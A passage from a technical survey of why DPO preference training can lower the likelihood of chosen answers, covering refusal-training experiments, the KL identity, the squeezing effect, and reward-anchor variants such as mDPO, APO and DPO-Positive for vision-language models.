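Razin and colleagues also produced a harmful fall in the chosen answer's likelihood in a realistic task. They tried to make two chat models that already refused many unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties.

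Because the models were already fairly safe, over 70 percent of the preference pairs were two refusals. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen refusals, and some of the probability shifted to answers that complied. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate.

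The refusal rate rose when they kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores. This supports their explanation, although the filtering changed more than how similar the two answers in each pair were. Training used 85 percent of 435 prompts, so the filtered set had about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, and the filtered runs must have taken far fewer steps. They also trained on a separate set of pairs, each with one refusal and one non-refusal by various models. There the chosen answers became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop, but those runs used a learning rate five times lower.

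The closest equivalent for images would be two answers that are both accurate, or that both contain the same hallucination, where one is preferred for its wording. Such pairs are common when a fairly good model writes both answers. A pair with one grounded answer and one hallucinated answer gives the model a clearer difference to learn, unless the two are identical except for one object.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that a fall in the chosen answer's likelihood is often harmless there. In mathematics, only a few answers are correct, so almost any probability the chosen answer loses goes to wrong ones. The same reasoning applies to counting objects or reading text in a picture, but a long description has many acceptable wordings that the probability can move to.

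### Interference from other pairs

The likelihood of a pair's chosen answer can also fall because of updates on other pairs. Training on pair $j$ changes the chosen log-probability of pair $i$ in proportion to $g_w^{(i)} \cdot (g_w^{(j)} - g_l^{(j)})$, which can be positive or negative.

The clearest case is an answer that is chosen for one prompt and rejected for another. If a picture contains a chair but no fork, "Yes" is the chosen answer to "Is there a chair?" and the rejected answer to "Is there a fork?" An update on the fork question also makes "Yes" less likely for the chair question, unless the model represents the two questions differently enough. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that the strength of this effect depends on the dot product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. In the prompts they checked, all these products were positive, so the updates carried over.

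They also show that pairs can interfere without contradicting each other. Even when both answers in pair $j$ differ from the chosen answer in pair $i$, training on $j$ lowers the likelihood of $i$'s chosen answer if the model assigns a higher probability to $j$'s chosen answer than to $j$'s rejected answer in the context of $i$. The fall can therefore worsen as the dataset grows, even if every label is right.

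### A fall that follows from the reference model

Another cause has nothing to do with pairs. If the answers being scored come from the reference model itself, their average log-ratio cannot be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so any change to the model's probabilities makes the average log-ratio negative. Suppose a question has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model, and training changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The best answer has become more likely, but the average log-ratio over the reference model's answers is −0.09.

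Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this identity to argue that likelihoods should decrease under DPO. They add that it applies to the average over all answers, and to the chosen answers only under certain conditions. How strongly it applies depends on who wrote the chosen answers. If $q$ is the distribution they come from, the identity becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

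so the chosen answers gain on average only if training has brought the model closer to their source than the reference model was.

Developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen answers first and then use the result as the reference model, as the original DPO paper recommends. The reference model then already imitates the source, so the first term is close to zero and the average chosen reward has to go negative. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues observed this with the 2.8-billion-parameter text model Pythia, which they trained to summarize Reddit posts. When they first fine-tuned it on the chosen summaries, both rewards fell during DPO while the margin grew. When they skipped this step, the average reward had little discernible trend and the chosen reward stayed above zero. Yang and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning, most chosen and rejected answers in their test data already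 had high likelihoods, which leaves them more room to fall than to rise.

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers cannot be the only cause, because the drops that Razin and colleagues found with one-token answers also occurred in models that had not been fine-tuned this way. The argument also applies more narrowly than some later accounts suggest. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes it as a proof that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen answer's likelihood, but that conclusion holds only if the chosen answers are distributed like the reference model's own.

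When both answers are on-policy, the reference model wrote them both, so the identity fixes the average over the two. Writing $M$ for the average margin on new pairs of this kind, the average chosen reward is

$$\bar r_w = \frac{M}{2} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

and the rejected reward is the same with a minus sign before $M/2$. With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 3 and a divergence of 20, the chosen reward is −0.5 and the rejected reward −3.5. A chosen reward below zero therefore means that the model has moved a long way from its reference compared with the margin it has gained.

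If a stronger model wrote the chosen answers and nobody fine-tuned on them first, the identity gives no reason to expect a fall. The chosen answers start out unlikely, so their likelihood has room to rise, and a negative chosen reward means the model has moved away from the answers it was supposed to learn. The DPO run of Huang and colleagues is consistent with this, since GPT-4o wrote the chosen descriptions and the chosen reward ended above zero.

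An expected fall can still be too large. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on the same summarization task with DPO and two related losses, using seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. As the average chosen reward on held-out data became more negative, the model's win rate rose and then dropped. Many runs reached their best result after a quarter of the training data. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and, up to a point, are even necessary for improvement. That conclusion has limits, because in the refusal experiment the model under training also wrote both answers, yet the fall did serious damage.

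### The squeezing effect

DPO keeps pushing the rejected answer down after it has become unlikely. In ordinary training on a correct answer, the push on a token's score shrinks to zero as the token's probability approaches one. But the push on a rejected token is proportional to one minus its probability, so it is strongest when the token is already rare. Only the factor $s$ weakens this push, and it does so slowly when beta is small.

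Pushing a token down also raises the scores of all the others, each in proportion to its current probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the result the squeezing effect. The table gives an example with four possible next words, where "cup" is the rejected word and each push has a step size of one.

| Word | Before | After the push on "cup" alone | After also pushing "cat" up as the chosen word |
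|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| fox | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| cup | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In the third column, the probability of "dog" rises by 8 percentage points. At most one of those points can come from "cup", and the rest come from "cat" and "fox". *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes this as taking probability from every answer except the one the model is most confident in.

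Ren and Sutherland suggested that the squeezing effect causes likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues disagree. As the last column shows, once the push on the chosen word "cat" is included, the two pushes' side effects on the "dog" and "fox" scores cancel, and "cat" gains. Razin and colleagues prove that in the setting Ren and Sutherland studied, where answers are one token long and the hidden embedding stays fixed during training, the chosen answer never becomes less likely.

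The proof does not cover longer answers. After two answers diverge, the rejected answer's tokens appear in contexts that never occur in the chosen answer, so training does not raise a chosen token there to offset the squeezing. Probability shifts toward tokens that were already likely in those contexts, and shared parameters can spread this effect to other answers. Squeezing may therefore contribute to a fall in the chosen answer's likelihood late in training, when the rejected answers have become very unlikely, but it is not a complete explanation.

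### Does the lost probability go to the language prior?

The causes so far apply equally to text. Huang and colleagues argue that there is also a problem specific to images, which they call visual anchor collapse. When words grounded in the picture lose probability, they argue, that probability "inevitably shifts toward high-frequency language priors", so the model writes what usually goes with the text and hallucinates more. This would make the fall far more serious in vision-language models, since it would defeat the purpose of the training.

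Their evidence is indirect. Standard DPO lowered InternVL3's POPE score from 88.48 to 86.89 in the 14-billion-parameter version and from 88.80 to 86.85 in the 8-billion version. But the chosen reward in their DPO run ended above zero, so POPE fell without displacement as formally defined. They also don't report the share of "yes" answers, so the lower scores could partly reflect a change in how readily the model says yes.

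They support the mechanism with an analysis of attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. In an example they present as representative, the DPO-trained model's attention shifted from the image towards the preceding text as the answer got longer. They compared this model with one trained by their own method, not with the model before training, so the example doesn't establish that DPO reduced attention to the image.

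Other work shows that probability can move away from both answers in a pair, but not that it goes to the language prior. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a text experiment in which probability shifted to answers outside the data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues observed the same in a small artificial task where a network chose among three actions at each step. Even after they fine-tuned the network on the chosen sequence, DPO training on a single preference moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. They also give an example where such a shift does not increase the loss. If the data contains both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", a model that gives A and B half the probability each has the same loss as one that gives all of it to a third answer.

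The two mechanisms above predict that different words gain probability. If squeezing is responsible, the gains go to words that the model already considered likely with the image in view, and these may well be correct. On Razin and colleagues' account, they go to tokens aligned with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens, which may be unrelated to the picture and to common usage. Under either mechanism, the words that gain may also be ones the language prior favors, but they don't have to be.

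A direct test would look at the words themselves. On held-out pairs, a developer can mark the object names in the chosen answers and record, before and after DPO, which words gain probability at those positions. The reference model, run on the same text with the image removed, shows what the language prior would put there, much as Rohrbach and colleagues used a text-only predictor to trace the invented fork. The hypothesis predicts three things:

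- object names lose more probability than words such as "on" or "the";
- the words that replace them are the ones the reference model predicts without the image;
- pairs with a larger fall show more of this replacement than pairs with a small one.

If the gains go mostly to synonyms or to other objects in the picture, the fall in the chosen answer's likelihood does not harm grounding. Until someone runs this test on a model whose chosen reward ends below zero, the claim that displacement causes hallucination in vision-language models remains a plausible hypothesis.

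### Which cause to check first

Once the developer has ruled out measurement errors, the checks below run from the cheapest to the most laborious.

| Check | What to compute | What it looks like if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from the reference model | Log-ratio per token on a few hundred answers sampled from the reference model before training | These answers lose about as much per token as the chosen answers, and the loss is spread over most pairs |
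| Similar pairs | Length-normalized CHES score, and the log-ratio of each token | The fall is concentrated in high-scoring pairs, both answers fall together from the first steps, and shared words after the point of difference lose probability |
| Conflicting pairs | Number of short answers that are chosen for some prompts and rejected for others | The chosen reward of short answers jumps up and down between evaluations, and one-word answers fall while long ones do not |
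| Squeezing | Rejected log-ratio per token over time, and the variety of sampled answers | The chosen reward falls late, after accuracy has levelled off, while the rejected answers keep dropping and samples become more alike |
| Shift to the language prior | The model's replacements for object names, with and without the image | Object names lose the most, and words that are likely without the image replace them |

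The sampled answers in the first check act as a control, because their average log-ratio must be negative after any change to the model. Suppose the reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen answers, and at the end of training the log-ratio per token is −0.15 for the chosen answers and −0.14 for the sampled ones. The chosen answers have then lost about as much likelihood as the sampled answers, and the remaining question is whether the overall drift is too large. If the chosen answers are at −0.40 instead, something is lowering their likelihood in particular, and the next step is to sort the pairs by similarity score and check whether the most similar pairs account for the extra drop.

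## Adding a reward anchor to the chosen answer

A developer who finds that the chosen answers are becoming less likely can change the data, the reference model or the loss. The reward anchor is a change to the loss. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so the anchor adds a second term that depends only on the chosen reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(m,q,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

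This is the DPO loss with a constant, $\delta$, in place of the rejected reward. Wang and colleagues introduced it in mDPO with $\delta = 0$, which compares the chosen answer's likelihood with its likelihood before training. They argue that chosen answers are often good, so making them less likely can harm the model.

With the anchor, the loss distinguishes between the two outcomes that looked identical under DPO alone:

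| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | DPO loss | Anchor loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| −3 | −6 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 3.10 |

The term costs almost nothing to compute, because every DPO step already produces the chosen reward.

### The full mDPO loss

The anchor is one of three terms in mDPO, which Wang and colleagues add together without weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

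The middle one is the image-contrast term, which they call conditional preference optimization (CoPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(m,q,y_w) - r_\theta(m',q,y_w)\big)$$

It compares the chosen answer's reward given the true image $m$ with its reward given a degraded copy $m'$. Since the text is the same in both cases, the model can lower this term only by responding to the difference between the images.

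Wang and colleagues make the degraded copy by "randomly cropping less than 20%" of the original image. This could mean that the crop keeps less than 20% of the image or removes that much. They say the result has too little visual information, which fits the first reading.

With a delta of zero, each term equals $\log 2$ before the first update, so the total loss should start at about 2.08. A different starting value suggests one of the measurement errors described earlier. The three terms should also be logged separately, because the total can fall while the anchor loss rises.

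### How the anchor changes an update

For a single pair, one gradient step on the DPO loss and the anchor together changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\beta\big[(a+b)\,g_w - a\,g_l\big], \qquad a = 1-\sigma(\text{margin}), \quad b = 1-\sigma(r_w - \delta)$$

where $r_w$ is the chosen reward, $a$ is the weight that DPO puts on the pair (written $s$ earlier) and $b$ is the weight of the anchor. The anchor pushes in the direction $g_w$, the same direction as ordinary supervised training on the chosen answer. Its strength depends on how far the chosen reward has moved. With a delta of zero, $b$ is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a reward of +2 and 0.88 at −2.

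The chosen answer now becomes less likely only if

$$g_w \cdot g_l > \Big(1 + \frac{b}{a}\Big)\,|g_w|^2$$

Under DPO alone, the factor on the right is 1. With the anchor, it is 2 at the first step, since $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5. If the chosen reward has dropped to −1 and the rejected reward to −4, $a$ is 0.047 and $b$ is 0.73, so the factor is about 16. Most of that increase comes from DPO's push weakening as the margin grows, since $a$ falls to about a tenth of its initial value while $b$ rises by less than half.

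The next table adds the anchor to the four cases from the previous section, in which the chosen gradient has length 3. The numbers are changes in log-probability at the first step, in the same units as before.

| Length of rejected gradient | Similarity | Chosen answer: DPO alone, with anchor | Rejected answer: DPO alone, with anchor | Gap: DPO alone, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | −3, +6 | −13, −1 | +10, +7 |
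| 5 | 0.5 | +1.5, +10.5 | −17.5, −10 | +19, +20.5 |
| 3 | 0.95 | +0.45, +9.45 | −0.45, +8.1 | +0.9, +1.35 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +4.2, +13.2 | +0.8, +5.6 | +3.4, +7.6 |

In the first row, the anchor reverses the fall, but the gap between the answers grows more slowly because raising the chosen answer also raises the rejected one, here by more. This happens whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $|g_w|^2$, which is also the condition for DPO alone to lower the chosen answer. The anchor therefore slows preference learning on exactly the pairs that need the anchor. In the third row, where the model treats the answers as almost identical, the anchor raises both by a similar amount and hardly separates them.

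Suppose the rejected gradient is seven times as long as the chosen one, with a similarity of 0.71, and that neither changes during training. Under DPO alone, the chosen reward drops by 0.1 for every unit of margin and reaches −0.3 at a margin of 3. With the anchor, it drops to about −0.12 as the margin approaches 2, then rises. The lower the reward is, the more strongly the anchor pushes it up.

The image-contrast term raises the likelihood of the chosen answer given the true image and lowers the likelihood of the same answer given the degraded image. The two gradients are probably similar, and if they are equal, they cancel and the condition above is unchanged. But the answer is usually harder to predict from the degraded image, which tends to make that gradient larger. The image-contrast term can then lower the chosen answer's likelihood given the true image by itself, and the anchor offsets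 this as well.

### Why a positive reward is not guaranteed

The anchor adds a penalty that the other terms in the formula can outweigh, so it doesn't guarantee a positive reward for chosen answers, although Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that it "forces the reward to be positive."

The anchor's weight starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so while the margin is still zero, the factor in the condition stays below 3 however far the chosen reward has fallen. If a pair's gradients overlap more than that, its chosen answer will keep losing likelihood until the margin grows. Updates on other pairs can also lower the chosen answer's likelihood, and the anchor's weight is almost the same at a chosen reward of −10 as at −4.

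At a chosen reward of zero, the anchor still pushes the reward up with half its maximum strength, and the push fades only gradually above that. Because the reward is a sum over tokens, long descriptions reach the range where the push is weak after only small changes in each token's contribution.

Very short answers never reach it. If the reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, the log-ratio cannot exceed 0.69, so the reward cannot exceed 0.07 and $b$ never drops below 0.48. For one-word answers, the anchor is in effect supervised training with a constant weight.

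The anchor also measures how much the answer's likelihood has changed relative to the reference model, not how likely the answer is. Suppose the reference model gives an off-policy answer of 100 tokens an average token probability of 0.2. When the reward reaches +4, that average is only 0.30, so the model is still very unlikely to write the answer, yet the anchor's weight has dropped to 0.02. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO's own weight similarly vanishes before an off-policy answer becomes likely enough for the model to produce it. They found that the average token log-probability of 200 heavily revised answers changed negligibly after DPO.

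### Anchoring the rejected answer or the degraded image

Wang and colleagues point out that a developer can also use an anchor to hold the rejected reward below a fixed value. They tested this on Bunny-v1.0-3B, which combines the SigLIP vision encoder with the Phi-2 language model.

They trained on the 10,000 Silkie pairs described earlier, with questions from LLaVA's example conversations. They ran three epochs (passes over the data) in batches of 32, or about 940 updates, with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, at rank 64. The plain DPO baseline used the same data and settings. The main experiments also included LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

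| What the anchors cover | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | CHAIR, answer level | CHAIR, object level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer only | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Chosen and rejected answers | 2.98 | 0.39 | 29.3 | 5.0 |
| Chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen answer with the degraded image | 2.85 | 0.40 | 34.7 | 6.1 |

The CHAIR figures come from 300 answers on Object HalBench. The answer-level rates of 27.0 and 29.3 percent correspond to 81 and 88 answers with a hallucination, a difference well within chance. The hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench differ by about three questions out of 96, which is also well within chance. The third row has 104 such answers on Object HalBench, roughly two standard errors more than the first, so anchoring everything probably did some harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra anchors bring no clear advantage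 and keep only the one on the chosen answer.

The gradients suggest why an anchor on the rejected answer helps so little. An anchor at zero adds a downward push with weight $d = \sigma(r_l)$, where $r_l$ is the rejected reward, so the factor in the condition becomes $(a+b)/(a+d)$. At the first step all three weights are 0.5 and the factor is 1, the same as under DPO alone, so the second anchor cancels the protection of the first. The protection returns later, and the factor is about 12 at a chosen reward of −1 and a rejected reward of −4. But if the similarity between the two answers causes the chosen answer's likelihood to fall, the harm occurs early in training.

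Anchoring the degraded image lowers the likelihood of a correct answer given a partial picture, including the words that the remaining part of the picture supports. The gradients for the two images overlap, so this also somewhat lowers the likelihood of the chosen answer given the true image.

### Later versions

Three later methods keep Wang and colleagues' formula and a delta of zero, but they differ in what they anchor and in how strongly the other loss terms counteract the anchor.

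Yang, Luo and colleagues' method, OPA-DPO, uses two chosen answers for every question. One is a reference answer from an existing dataset, and the other is the model's own answer after GPT-4V corrected its errors with as few changes as possible. The rejected answer is the uncorrected original. The loss contains a preference term and an anchor for each chosen answer. The anchors have a weight of 1.0 and the image-contrast terms 0.2, whereas mDPO gives both a weight of 1. They applied the method to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, with 4,800 training examples and a beta of 0.1. They write that the fall in the chosen answer's likelihood hurt performance in their experiments, and that leaving out the anchor made the model more prone to repeating itself endlessly.

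C3PO is a method for models that write a reasoning trace before the final answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, apply one preference loss to the trace alone and another to the trace and the answer together. Each has its own anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(z_w) - \delta\big) - \lambda\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(z_w, y_w) - \delta\big)$$

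Here $z_w$ is the chosen trace, $y_w$ is the chosen final answer, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second preference loss. The value of $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 2.0, depending on the model. The total loss is the trace loss, plus $\lambda$ times the combined loss, plus the anchor with weight 1.0. Another model corrects the chosen trace, and a compression tool then removes about a tenth of its tokens.

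The final answer gets less protection than the formula suggests, because the reward of the whole output is the reward of the trace plus the reward of the answer given the trace. If the trace has gained 3 and the answer has lost 2, the whole output is at +1. The anchors on the trace and the whole output then push with weights of 0.05 and 0.27, although the answer has become less likely. A developer who uses this version should log the final answer's reward separately, and could anchor it directly.

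The anchor is also weaker relative to the preference loss in C3PO, because each chosen output is compared with three rejected ones. Each comparison adds a DPO term, but the loss has only one anchor for the chosen output. The model wrote the first rejected output normally, the second from an image with 30 percent masked, and the third under a prompt that told it to invent details. At the first step, the chosen output becomes less likely if its average overlap with the rejected ones exceeds 1.33 times $|g_w|^2$, compared with 2 times for a single rejected answer. Raising the threshold to 2 times would take an anchor weight of 3.

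*Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) applies all three terms of mDPO unchanged to Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound as input. The degraded inputs are recordings that were silenced, reversed, partly masked or overlaid with noise. The answers are single letters for multiple-choice questions, or "yes" and "no". A single-token answer cannot gain much reward, so the anchor hardly weakens and acts as steady supervised training on the correct option. That may be why removing the anchor reduced accuracy more than removing either of the other two terms. It also makes the result a poor guide to the anchor's effect on long image descriptions.

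They also tried five values of beta on the validation questions. Accuracy was 64.4 percent at 0.05, peaked at 71.4 percent at 0.20 and was 70.0 percent at 0.25. Beta scales the effect of all three terms, so these results don't show whether a larger beta helps the anchor in particular.

### Choosing delta and the weight

Wang et al. write that the anchor value should depend on the data and on how the model is meant to behave, but all the comparisons they report use zero. Fang et al. and Cosgrove et al. also use zero, citing earlier work. One practical advantage of zero is that it means "as likely as before training" for every answer length and every beta. Any other value means something different for a 20-token caption than for a 500-token description.

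Changing delta shifts the range of rewards over which the anchor is strong:

| Chosen reward | Anchor weight, delta −2 | Anchor weight, delta 0 | Anchor weight, delta +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| +2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

A positive delta keeps the anchor strong for longer, which makes it more like plain supervised training. A negative delta lets the likelihood fall somewhat and makes the anchor act mainly against large falls. With a beta of 0.1, a delta of −2 leaves the anchor weak until the log-ratio approaches −20.

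A multiplier $w$ on the anchor term changes the factor in the condition to $1 + w\,b/a$. At the first step, a weight of 0.2 gives 1.2 and a weight of 2 gives 3. The weight matters less later in training, because $a$ becomes so small that even a weight of 0.2 gives a factor of about 4 at a chosen reward of −1 and a rejected reward of −4. So if the chosen reward drops in the first few hundred steps, raising the weight is the more direct fix. If it stays steady at first and declines late, the anchor already dominates each pair's own update, so interference from other pairs is a more likely cause and a larger weight is unlikely to help.

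Beta also affects how quickly the anchor's weight rises as an answer's log-ratio falls. When the log-ratio falls to −10, a beta of 0.1 raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.73, whereas 0.01 raises it only to 0.52. With a very small beta, the anchor pushes almost equally hard on answers that have fallen and answers that haven't.

### When an anchor at zero works against the data

An anchor at zero assumes that the chosen answers should become more likely, or at least not less likely. The KL argument gives one exception. If the reference model already imitates the source of the chosen answers, their average reward has to fall below zero as the model changes, so the anchor resists that change. This is unlikely to matter in mDPO, because other models wrote the Silkie answers and Wang and colleagues describe no supervised training on them before preference training.

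OPA-DPO includes such a stage, two epochs of supervised training on the same chosen answers that it later anchors, but the conflict is probably small. Yang, Luo and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.025 per token between the final 7-billion-parameter model and its reference. For a 100-token answer, that would imply an expected chosen reward of about −0.25 at a beta of 0.1, where the anchor's weight is 0.56, compared with 0.50 at zero reward. (They measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the identity, but the two are close when both are small.) If a run drifted ten times as far, the expected reward would be −2.5, and the anchor would strongly counteract the drift.

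The other exception is when the model already writes better answers than the chosen ones. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dataset whose chosen answers score 8 out of 10 and whose rejected answers score 6. A model that usually writes answers worth 9 may get worse if it learns to produce the chosen ones. They estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80 percent of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback.

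They therefore propose two losses for text-only models. APO-zero raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both and the rejected one more:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 epochs on each of four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, and tested every checkpoint on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the best checkpoint and then for the average over all checkpoints.

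| Who wrote the answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | +1.10, −0.74 | +0.80, −1.99 | +2.70, +0.64 |
| The model itself, both answers | +4.00, +0.56 | +4.65, +0.02 | +3.65, +1.60 |
| The model itself (rejected), with GPT-4-turbo's minimal revision (chosen) | +0.55, −1.68 | +7.65, +2.93 | −1.05, −5.22 |
| The model itself (rejected), with a new answer by GPT-4-turbo (chosen) | −5.00, −6.94 | −1.70, −2.72 | −6.50, −12.51 |

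The first and third rows support their argument. Lowering the likelihood of the chosen answers worked best when they were mostly worse than the model's own, and raising it worked best when a stronger model had improved them. They also recommend APO-zero when the model wrote both answers, but it did better only at the best checkpoint, and APO-down did better on average. The last row shows that good chosen answers are not enough. All three losses made the model worse, whereas supervised training on the chosen answers improved it by 2.45 points at its best checkpoint.

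Raising the likelihood of the chosen answers made sense for Bunny, a small model, because many of the answers in Silkie came from stronger ones. Training a 2026 model on the same pairs may pull it towards worse answers. One way to check is to have the reference model answer a few hundred of the training questions and let a judge compare those answers with the chosen ones. If the judge usually prefers the reference model's answers, the anchor should be weaker, have a negative delta or apply only to pairs in which the chosen answer is better. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest a similar selection for their own losses, using an existing reward model to score each pair, but leave it to future work.

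### Other methods called "anchored"

Wang and colleagues call their anchor term "anchored preference optimization", the same name that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues gave to their family of losses two months later. The latter define the family broadly enough to include any preference loss with an extra constraint on one of the rewards, so mDPO's anchor would count. The formulas behave differently, however, because APO-zero has no logarithm. Its push on the chosen answer is strongest at a reward of zero and fades in both directions:

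| Chosen reward | Push from mDPO's anchor | Push on the chosen answer from APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

APO-zero's gradient on a chosen answer becomes small once the answer's likelihood has fallen far, while the gradient from mDPO's anchor is largest there. The small gradient keeps a few extreme pairs, which may be mislabeled, from dominating the updates, but it also makes APO-zero a poor remedy for a fall that has already happened. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' runs, APO-zero produced the highest chosen rewards on held-out pairs and also the highest rejected rewards, as one would expect when the two answers' gradients overlap.

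They also describe a paired version of KTO, another preference loss, in which the anchor moves. It pushes the chosen reward above beta times the divergence between the trained model and its reference, which amounts to a delta that starts at zero and rises as the model drifts. But by the KL argument, the chosen reward should fall as the model drifts if the chosen answers resemble the reference model's own.

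*ADPO* (Wang, 2025), which is by a different author from mDPO, uses "anchored" in another sense. The name stands for anchored direct preference optimization, and the anchor is the reference model. The method subtracts the reference model's log-probability of each answer from the trained model's, divides the difference by a temperature $\tau$, and turns the results into a probability distribution over the answers in a group. The loss measures how far this distribution is from a target distribution. ADPO can therefore handle more than two answers at once, as well as uncertain preferences. The paper's experiments concentrate on noisy labels.

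For two answers and a certain preference, the loss reduces to

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

which is the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues with $\beta = 1/\tau$. The paper presents standard DPO as the special case with a uniform reference model, but the original DPO loss already contains the reference model. Adding the same amount to both log-ratios leaves ADPO's loss unchanged. The paper counts this as an advantage because it cancels biases that affect a whole group of answers, but it also means that ADPO puts no floor under the chosen reward.

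The same check works for any loss that a paper describes as anchored. It compares the loss at a chosen reward of +2 and a rejected reward of −1 with the loss at −3 and −6. If the two values are equal, the loss cannot prevent likelihood displacement. If the second is higher, the loss favours keeping the chosen answer likely. With APO-down the second value is lower, because that loss is meant to push the chosen answer down.

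## Adding a likelihood or divergence term to the loss

The reward anchor stops pushing up the chosen answer's likelihood once it is clearly higher than under the reference model. Other terms added to the DPO loss for the same purpose respond differently to the chosen reward. DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model. A likelihood term pushes the chosen answer's likelihood up at any reward, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference whether the chosen answer has become more or less likely.

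### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug*, subtracts a penalty from the margin inside the DPO loss. In terms of the implicit rewards, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda\,\max(0, -r_w)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive weight. While the chosen reward is zero or higher, this is the DPO loss. Below zero, the expression in brackets becomes $(1+\lambda)r_w - r_l$, and one gradient step changes the parameters by

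$$\Delta\theta = \eta\beta\, s'\big[(1+\lambda)\,g_w - g_l\big], \qquad s' = 1-\sigma\big((1+\lambda)r_w - r_l\big)$$

The chosen answer then loses likelihood only if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $(1+\lambda)|g_w|^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the factor is 2, the same as the reward anchor gives at the first step. But DPO-Positive gives no protection at the first step, because both rewards start at zero and the penalty stays at zero until the chosen answer's likelihood falls.

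DPO-Positive's penalty is inside the sigmoid, so it also pushes the rejected answer down harder. At a chosen reward of −2 and a rejected reward of −5, DPO pushes the rejected answer down with a weight of 0.047. DPO-Positive with a $\lambda$ of 1 uses a weight of 0.27, almost six times as much, even though the answer is already very unlikely. The reward anchor does not change this weight.

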